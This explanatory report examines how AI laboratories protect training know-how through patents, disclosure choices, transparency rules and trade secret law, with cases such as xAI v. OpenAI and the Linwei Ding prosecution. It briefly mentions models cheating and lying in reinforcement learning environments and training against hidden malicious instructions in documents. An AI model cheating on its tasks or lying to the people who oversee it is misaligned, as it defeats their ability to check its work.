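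Google could still enforce its patents. An American court can award damages for infringement up to six years before a suit, and delay alone does not prevent a patent owner from collecting them. A defendant might escape liability by proving that Google's conduct had misled it into believing that Google would never sue. Otherwise Google can wait, and for a few years after the patents expire it could still sue over infringement that took place before they expired. It might decide to sue if it fell far behind in AI and had less to fear from countersuits, or if a rival sued it first.

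### Would the patents survive a challenge?

A defendant would first look for earlier work that contained the same invention. The references listed in Shazeer and colleagues' second patent are a good place to start. They include the papers by Parikh, Lin and Gehring and their colleagues that already contained much of the transformer, and a February 2017 paper by Michał Daniluk and colleagues on a language model that attended to earlier words. That model split each word's vector into separate parts, one used as a key, one as a value and one to predict the next word.

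Claim 1 does not exclude recurrence, although the patent's description stresses the advantages of doing without it. This makes the claim broader, since a rival cannot escape it by adding a recurrent layer. But Google also loses the clearest way to distinguish the claim from earlier attention models such as Daniluk's, which was recurrent. It would have to rely on finer differences, such as how the queries, keys and values are derived.

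The examiner considered Daniluk's paper and granted the patent anyway. In court, a defendant would have to prove invalidity by "clear and convincing" evidence, and juries may hesitate to overrule an examiner who saw the same documents. A defendant could instead ask the Patent Office to review the claims, where the burden of proof is lower. Both routes are expensive, and American parties usually pay their own lawyers even when they win. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to fight, but *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* points out that these costs can let the owner of a weak patent extract a settlement from a small company.

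The second ground for challenging a patent is Section 101 of the US Patent Act, which defines what can be patented. Courts have long held that abstract ideas, including mathematics, cannot be. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court set a two-step test for software. A judge first decides whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the claim survives only if it adds something inventive, and running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

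The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* in April 2025. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show. The court held that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not patentable, but it did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

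*Ex parte Desjardins* then showed what such an improvement might look like. The case concerned a Google DeepMind application for a way of training a model on new tasks without it losing its ability to do the old ones. In September 2025, a Patent Office panel that included the agency's director, John Squires, threw out a rejection under Section 101 because the method improved how the model itself worked. The panel left in place a separate rejection of the same claims as obvious, but warned against treating AI inventions as unpatentable in general. The Office later made the decision binding on its examiners and judges, though it does not bind the courts.

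The transformer patents are on the safer side of this line. They cover the design of a neural network, and their description explains why the design trains faster and handles distant words better. A defendant would answer that claim 1 consists of calculations on lists of numbers, and that the promised speed depends on leaving out recurrence, which the claim does not require. This argument could succeed, because courts look for the improvement in the claims and not just in the description.

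How an applicant words a claim therefore matters a great deal. Baek's *Claiming the Attention Layer* describes one approach, which is to claim what a transformer does rather than how it does it. Such a claim can secure broad coverage, but a court may strike it down. In 1853 the Supreme Court rejected Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electric current for printing characters at a distance, because he had invented only one way of doing it.

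### The suits of 2026

The risk of a countersuit against its products discourages Google from suing over its patents. That risk doesn't deter universities or companies that only own patents, and several of them went to court in 2026.

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in Delaware over two patents on brain-inspired computing. The suit was thought to be the first patent case against the company, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. The foundation wants damages and an order to stop the alleged infringement, and its complaint singles out the coding tool Claude Code. The professors behind the patents work largely on spiking neural networks, which imitate how real neurons fire and differ considerably from transformers. The foundation may therefore struggle to show that Claude contains every element of its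 patent claims.

In September, Quinn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* that Many Worlds 2T Innovations had sued OpenAI over five patents. The title indicates that the patents concern functions built around a language model more than the design of the model itself.

The suits by Flinn AI Technologies, a Texas company, come closest to the transformer. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported that Flinn had sued Anthropic over a set of patents on attention. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that Flinn filed a parallel case against OpenAI on the same day, 12 November 2026. ChatGPT wrote this analysis from the two complaints, so its details deserve some caution. It describes five patents with a total of 1,080 claims, all issued in 2025, from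 applications dating back to August 2015 and January 2016.

Those dates are earlier than Google's, so the 2017 paper can't invalidate the patents if their claims are entitled to the earlier dates. But Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already added attention to a translation system in 2014. If Flinn reads its claims broadly enough to cover any use of attention, that work probably makes them invalid. If it reads them narrowly, it has to show that Claude and ChatGPT contain the specific arrangement its inventors described before the transformer existed. Because the patents issued in 2025, the defendants will also want to know when Flinn's lawyers wrote the claims and whether the 2015 and 2016 descriptions support them.

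Even a victory for Flinn would be unlikely to stop anyone from building transformers. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), courts have seldom ordered a company to stop selling a product when the patent owner doesn't compete with it and money would be adequate compensation. A court would more likely award a royalty. That could be expensive, but every developer using the same design could face the same demand, so it would do little to change which laboratory is ahead. Google's own patents wouldn't protect it from such a demand.

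More patent cases are probably coming, although many may concern chips. In *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026), the patent litigator Christian Hurt compares what is starting to happen with the lawsuits that followed the internet boom. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has filed three patent suits against cloud companies since May 2026, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. The latest is about a chip design in Microsoft's data centres.

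### Patenting a training method

Patents are even less useful for protecting training know-how. A rival's architecture is often visible, but a learning-rate schedule or a way of filtering data leaves few traces in the finished model. A patent owner needs reasonable grounds for a suit before it can make a rival hand over internal documents, and it would rarely have such grounds. The Patent Office also normally publishes an application after 18 months, so rivals everywhere could read the method, and those in countries without a matching patent could use it freely. If outsiders can't detect a method, a laboratory will usually do better to keep it secret.

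If a laboratory keeps a method secret, someone else may invent the same method and patent it. American law gives the earlier user a defence in some cases, but only if it was using the method commercially in the United States at least a year before the other party filed or published. A laboratory that wants certainty can publish the method itself, which lawyers call defensive publication. This costs almost nothing and stops anyone from later getting a valid patent on it.

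The transformer paper had this effect, whether or not Google intended it. After June 2017, OpenAI could not have patented the basic design and stopped Google or anyone else from using it. Google had filed its own application before the paper came out, so it could still seek a patent. A laboratory with a new training method can do the same, but patenting and publishing both reveal the method. Defensive publication therefore makes sense when rivals are about to find the method anyway, or when the laboratory has moved on to something better.

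## What do leading laboratories still publish, and what do they keep back?

The companies with the most capable closed models now keep nearly everything they know about training secret instead of patenting or publishing it. They do publish hundreds of pages about how the models behave. Developers of open-weight models usually explain more about how they built them, but few release the training text.

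### The turn from openness

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It began doing so the next year with GPT-2, whose weights it released in stages between February and November 2019. But in August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They had found most of what they needed in OpenAI's paper.

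OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. In its March 2023 technical report, it confirmed that the model was a transformer, trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI also reported predicting GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But it plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so rivals could see that such forecasts worked without learning how big the model was.

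Google also began to restrict publication at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists and reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

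An embargo delays rivals by six months, but the review process could matter more because a paper that fails it may never come out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the review process particularly affected work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

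### What a system card contains

Closed laboratories now publish a system card with each major model, mostly about safety tests and capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but less than one page covers training data and process. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names its web crawler, mentions removing duplicates, and covers post-training in a sentence. For the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section for Anthropic's next models, released in November.

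In a similar section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it filtered diverse datasets and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. In the safety summary, it credits the model's better behaviour partly to changes in the mix of pre-training data and in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. A rival could take this as a hint about where to look, but would still have to work out which data to change and how.

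Some of the safety material is more useful to competitors. Anthropic reviews cases of cheating and lying in its reinforcement learning environments, so other developers can learn what to look for in their own. OpenAI describes training the model against an automated attacker so that it learns to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The model's success rate on one test of this ability rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Knowing that an approach works is valuable even without the details, because it makes a team more willing to keep funding the approach after early failures.

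Companies also disclose some facts about training at launch events. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. That number alone isn't enough to calculate the training compute, which also depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that rate, 100,000 of them do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. A month of training would then take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and four months about 4 × 10²⁶.

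### How much more do open developers reveal?

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with three kinds of open release. The OpenAI column draws on the system card's account of training, the launch announcement, and a summary of training data that OpenAI published under European law. DeepSeek published its V3 and R1 reports in December 2024 and January 2025, and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025.

| Layer | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (Chinese, open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) | Llama 4 (American, open-weight) |
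| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Nothing specific | In full | In full | Most of it |
| Recipe | Uses reinforcement learning; no settings | Stages and main settings | Stages, settings and code | Stages in outline |
| Data mix | Over 10 trillion text tokens; broad types of source | Total size; little about sources | The text itself | Total size; broad types of source |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | No list | Types of problem and scoring rules | The tasks themselves | How Meta chose them, in outline |
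| Compute | Over 100,000 GPUs | Chip type and GPU hours | Chip type and training time | GPU hours and emissions |
| Failed experiments | None | Two, briefly | Many trials, plus intermediate checkpoints | An occasional lesson |

DeepSeek's R1 report describes two approaches that failed: scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching systematically through possible answers. The researchers explain why both fell short but acknowledge that others might make them work. Reading this explanation could save a competitor weeks, or could lead it to wrongly give up on an idea that would have suited its own system.

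Outsiders can study Olmo 3's training process as well as its result. The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of post-training. It also released three lines of post-training: one optimised for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) used such checkpoints to track how post-training changed what models did with information they already contained. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-6 Astra, or with an open-weight model whose developer releases only the final version.

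Most open releases fall short on disclosing their training data. In August 2026, Mozilla checked sixteen notable ones for the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires, and found that none supplied it (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). *K2-Horizon* gives much more detail about its data. It reports that the team used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, meaning text written by other models, and chose the data mix by predicting how each candidate would affect benchmark scores in a full-size run.

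### Measuring transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Of these, 34 concerned "upstream" matters such as data, compute and training methods, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

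The final average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Among companies in both of the last two editions, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. But the researchers had replaced or changed 91 of the 100 questions and made several harder, which may explain much of the fall. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped submitting their own reports, and companies that submit them generally score higher.

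A few direct comparisons give better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. About half the companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

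The upstream score is the most relevant to training know-how, since a company can earn points elsewhere for a whistleblower policy or clear terms of use. The average upstream score was 9.2 out of 34 and the median was 6. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got three points or fewer, and Mistral got none. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their model weights and did well on basic information such as size and architecture, but they scored only 32 and 26 overall.

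IBM got all 34 upstream points. It broke down the $10 million cost of a Granite model with 8 billion parameters into $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for testing settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training. This shows that a large company can disclose such things, but IBM was also giving up less, because a frontier laboratory would learn little from the budget of such a small model. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most compute were the most secretive about it.

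### Why some companies still publish

Recruitment is still one reason to publish, as it was for Google in 2017. In one dataset of hiring by AI companies, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Nolan reports that Zeki Data, the firm behind the figures, thinks DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have contributed to the fall. They can't be the main explanation, though, because Anthropic says very little about how it trains its models and still hired 22 such people in 2025 for every one who left. Current and former DeepMind employees also pointed to low morale, large cash offers from rivals, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

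A technical report also advertises the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes many comparisons with other models. In one, DeepSeek's model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 350 of 527 requests for reports in Chinese. Readers are more likely to trust such results when they can download the model and check them. For a company with little reputation abroad, that trust may be worth more than keeping its architecture secret.

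Other companies give models away because they sell something customers need alongside the models, which economists call a complement. Nvidia sells chips and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so both benefit when more people run AI models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM, also disclose far more about data and compute than the rest, probably because their customers ask where the data came from before signing a contract.

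Publishing can also help a company set standards. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama would not hurt Meta's business, because Meta did not depend on selling access to models, and that Meta would benefit if other companies built their tools around Llama. But a company can set a standard without revealing how it trains its models. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, and many of its competitors adopted it.

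### Why others stopped

A developer that spends heavily on experiments has a competitive reason to keep the results from rivals, and by 2023 those results were clearly valuable. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two, though he expected safety to become more important.

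Safety has become a stronger reason to withhold details since then. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without Fable's protections. A detailed training recipe is less dangerous than the weights because using it takes a great deal of compute, but it could still help a well-funded developer with weaker safeguards build a similar model.

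This argument is much weaker for facts about data. Disclosing which websites a model was trained on would rarely help anyone attack a computer network, and it would help researchers check whether the model had seen the answers to its tests. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers keep their data sources secret because copyright owners are suing several of them, and a list of sources would give those owners evidence. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

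### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, main design choices, data and compute, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation covers much of how a model is made, but officials have to keep it confidential, so rivals don't see it. Developers must also give companies that build products on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, subject to protection for trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

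The public gets a summary of the training content, which the Act's preamble says should be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little such a summary can reveal. OpenAI gave the size of its text data only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The European Commission's 2025 template asks large developers to list the top 10% of domain names they crawled, ranked by amount of content, but OpenAI gave only categories such as academic repositories and document-sharing services.

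The most useful detail for a competitor may be about synthetic data. OpenAI generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models in areas where data was scarce. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. But the summary doesn't give the proportions a rival would need to copy the mix.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risks and applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. When they release a new model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require anyone to publish a model's architecture, training recipe or data mix. Developers may remove trade secrets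 from the documents they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block it, arguing that even a summary would force it to reveal trade secrets.

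## When does trade secret law protect a training method?

A training method can be a trade secret if it is valuable because rivals don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The owner can then sue people who obtain the method dishonestly, but not a rival who works it out independently. In practice, the law protects files much more than it protects what engineers remember. That matters in California, where an engineer can leave one laboratory and immediately join a competitor.

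### The legal test

The main American statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A company suing under it must show that it has a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret through improper means, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

Trade secret law protects information only if it has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. One rough measure of that value is what a rival would have to spend to learn the same thing. For example, the Olmo 3 team used about 37,000 chip-hours to test four learning rates. If the team had kept the result secret, a rival paying $2 per chip-hour would have spent about $74,000 to repeat the test.

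Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI pointed to confidentiality agreements, restricted access to code, and monitoring of unusual downloads. It also required departing employees to certify that they had returned or deleted everything confidential.

Improper means include theft, bribery, deception, espionage and breaking a duty of confidentiality. Persuading someone to break such a duty also counts, so the owner can sometimes sue the thief's new employer, but only if the employer knew, or had reason to know, that the information came from a breach.

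The Act expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how something was made by studying it. Lawyers disagree about how far this freedom extends to distillation. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies. The court held that the jury had been wrongly instructed that the defendant, XP Power, had to prove that people could have discovered Comet's secrets lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. An AI laboratory suing there would therefore probably have to prove that its method was hard to discover, which could be difficult if several competitors had already found something similar.

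Workers may also take their general skill and experience to a new job. An engineer who has learned to recognise an unstable training run can use that ability anywhere, but can't take the old employer's confidential list of settings. Memorising the list instead of copying it is usually no defence, though it makes the owner's case much harder to prove. A lot of knowledge falls between these two examples, and its legal status is unclear. This probably includes most of what a laboratory wants when it hires an experienced researcher.

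European law is similar. A 2016 EU directive uses almost the same definition, permits independent discovery and the testing of lawfully obtained products, and lets employees use skills they honestly acquired at work. It also allows courts to act against goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. This might cover a model trained with a stolen training method, although it isn't clear that a model counts as goods.

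China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law also requires secrecy, commercial value and protective measures, and Chinese courts accept independent development and reverse engineering as defences. The most important difference is that American law requires the owner to prove theft, whereas Chinese law has since 2019 required the defendant to disprove it once the owner presents preliminary evidence. The owner can do this, for example, by showing that the defendant had access to the secret and used something substantially the same.

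### Applying the test to five items

A laboratory's know-how includes many things that qualify as trade secrets but that it would struggle to defend in court.

| Item | Can it be a trade secret? | Could a rival get there alone? | Could the owner prove theft? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-rate schedule | Yes, if unpublished | Yes, with enough trial runs | Rarely |
| Data-filtering pipeline | Yes, especially the code | It could build an equivalent | Sometimes, if someone copied files |
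| Reinforcement learning environment | Yes | It could build or buy a similar one | Sometimes, if someone copied files |
| Knowledge that an approach failed | In principle | Yes, by failing too | Almost never |
| Trained weights | Yes, until the owner releases them | No | Usually, if it can inspect the rival's weights |

The formula for the 2017 transformer's learning rate is public, so nobody can claim it as a trade secret. The exact settings for a new model could still be one. But engineers at every laboratory search for good settings in much the same way, so two teams can easily arrive at nearly the same numbers, and a match is weak evidence of theft.

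A data-filtering pipeline is easier to protect because it is a lot of code, often with small models that score web pages and thresholds for keeping them. But an engineer could still leave with a lesson as short as Microsoft AI's about Wikipedia markup.

A company also has to be specific about what its secret is. A lack of specificity was part of the problem with xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The decision doesn't rule out trade secret protection for facts about training data. By July California had asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure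 Law Helps Consumers*.

A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks and the software that runs and scores a model's attempts at them. It might contain a broken program for the model to repair and hidden tests to check the repair. The code and tests can be secret, but the idea of training a model to repair programs is common knowledge. Laboratories also buy environments from outside suppliers. Unless the contract prevents it, a supplier could sell a similar environment to a competitor, and the original buyer would have no grounds for complaint.

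Knowledge that an approach failed can also qualify as a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work. Such knowledge could save an AI laboratory months, but its use is hard to prove. A rival uses it by not running an experiment, which leaves no stolen code to find, and the rival can usually give another reason for its choice. An engineer who has watched an idea fail can also hardly be expected to recommend it at the next job.

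Trained weights are the easiest item to protect. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that frontier weights and private training methods "comfortably satisfy" the legal definition of a trade secret. But only the weights are nearly impossible to reproduce by chance. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run with the same recipe gives different weights, and a near-identical set is almost certainly a copy. Further training changes a copy's weights but often leaves them recognisably close to the original.

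### Patent or secrecy?

Suppose a laboratory discovers a reinforcement learning method that reaches the same performance with 30% less compute. It could apply for a patent or keep the method secret.

| | Patent | Secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term | 20 years from the full filing | As long as the method stays secret |
| Disclosure | Normally public after 18 months | None |
| What the owner has to prove | That the rival uses the method | That the rival obtained, used or disclosed it improperly |
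| If a rival discovers the method independently | The owner can still sue | The owner has no claim |

A patent has an advantage over secrecy when rivals are likely to rediscover the method. Suppose five rivals each have an independent 20% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that none of them has found it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, after one year and 11% after two. In this example, secrecy would probably not protect a lead for long, but a patent owner could still demand payment from everyone who found the method later.

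As with other training methods, though, the owner could rarely tell who owed it money. On these numbers, secrecy looks better if the laboratory expects to have another improvement ready in a year or two.

### xAI v. Li

The first big trade secret dispute between frontier laboratories began with Xuechen Li, an engineer who joined xAI in February 2024 and worked on every part of its technology. xAI alleges that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning to take a job at OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that xAI also alleges Li confessed at meetings in mid-August and in a handwritten note, but had already changed the password to an account containing the files. FBI agents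 searched his home, car and hotel room on 27 August, and xAI sued him the next day.

xAI quickly got most of what it asked for. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Rita Lin signed on 2 September, Li had to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. He could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or even discuss it with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The restriction depended on the files. Once they were gone, this part of the order would no longer stop Li from taking what he remembered to a rival.

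Li then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to give evidence but could refuse individual questions. She later scheduled a 2 December 2025 hearing on a longer injunction. There appears to be no public report of a final judgment or of criminal charges against Li.

### xAI v. OpenAI

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. It accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get xAI's secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Besides Li, xAI accused an engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and a senior finance executive of taking its data centre plans to OpenAI.

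OpenAI replied a week later that xAI's employees had "every right to go where they choose", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Trade-Secret Suit From xAI* (2025) reported. OpenAI also said it had withdrawn Li's offer before he started, and that Fraiture had deleted whatever he downloaded before joining.

xAI filed a more detailed complaint in October. It claimed secrets in the source code of its model Grok, in its training and fine-tuning processes, and in the cabling, power and cooling of its data centres. It also alleged that Li and Fraiture had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal, and had downloaded files while negotiating their new jobs.

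Lin dismissed this complaint on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had not alleged that OpenAI told them to steal anything or that they used stolen material once they worked there. Tishler (2026) points out in *XAI V. OpenAI* that xAI's earlier victory had made its case harder, because the order against Li kept him out of OpenAI and xAI therefore could not argue that he had used its secrets there.

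Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI's amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that by asking Li to talk about his work at xAI, OpenAI had encouraged him to reveal confidential information.

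Lin rejected this on 15 June, holding that asking someone about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Interviewers ask such questions because past work is the best evidence of what a candidate can do. A candidate can explain how they approached a problem without giving away the employer's code or settings. If the question alone were improper, almost every technology company would break the law whenever it interviewed someone from a competitor.

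xAI also had to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might be revealing secrets, and Lin found that it had not, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). At most, xAI had described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the Act. She dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning that xAI could not file it again.

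Lin considered only whether xAI's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim, not whether they were true, as heise online's *AI secrets* explains. The decision therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI did nothing wrong. xAI needed OpenAI's internal records to show what had happened to its files, but a court normally orders a defendant to hand over records only after the complaint has passed this stage.

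Owners of other technologies have sometimes solved this problem with evidence visible from outside the competitor. Beck Reed Riden describes how WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an injunction in 2019 against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed it independently so quickly. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place. This approach would be harder to use against OpenAI, which already had leading models before it recruited from xAI and releases better ones every few months, so a better model after a new hire proves very little.

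xAI, now part of SpaceX, has appealed. In its opening brief of 24 August 2026, it argued that Lin's decision set "an impossibly high bar", according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. Meanwhile OpenAI has asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, for which it must convince her that xAI sued in bad faith.

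Apple has since alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, which xAI could not do. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple employees to bring confidential designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions during their interviews, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. The case concerns consumer devices, not training methods.

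### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors had an easier task with Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, because they didn't have to show that a rival company had used the information. They only had to prove that Ding knowingly took trade secrets, intended to benefit someone other than Google, and knew that Google would be harmed.

Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The 2024 indictment described how Ding pasted material into a notes app on a work laptop and converted it to PDF files before uploading it. The files concerned the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, including chip designs. Ding therefore took mostly infrastructure knowledge, in written form.

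In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trade secret convictions stood, but Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

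Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

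A year in prison is a serious deterrent for an engineer who could earn millions honestly. But the restitution is tiny compared with what Google spends on its data centres, and people who have read a secret still know it after someone is sentenced for stealing it. The case also offers little help against an engineer who leaves with only experience.

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

The most direct way to stop that engineer from helping a rival is a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 it has treated them as void even if the employee signed them in another state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

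Courts in some other states can reach a similar result without a contract, under the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The former employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't do it without using confidential information. California courts rejected this doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would have given employers a non-compete agreement that the employee never signed. Tishler explains that an employer in California has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret, no matter how likely future use seems.

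Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows, and must respect state laws that protect the freedom to work. Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable, so a laboratory can forbid a departing researcher to reveal its training method. But it has little way of knowing whether the researcher uses that knowledge to steer new colleagues away from one experiment and toward another.

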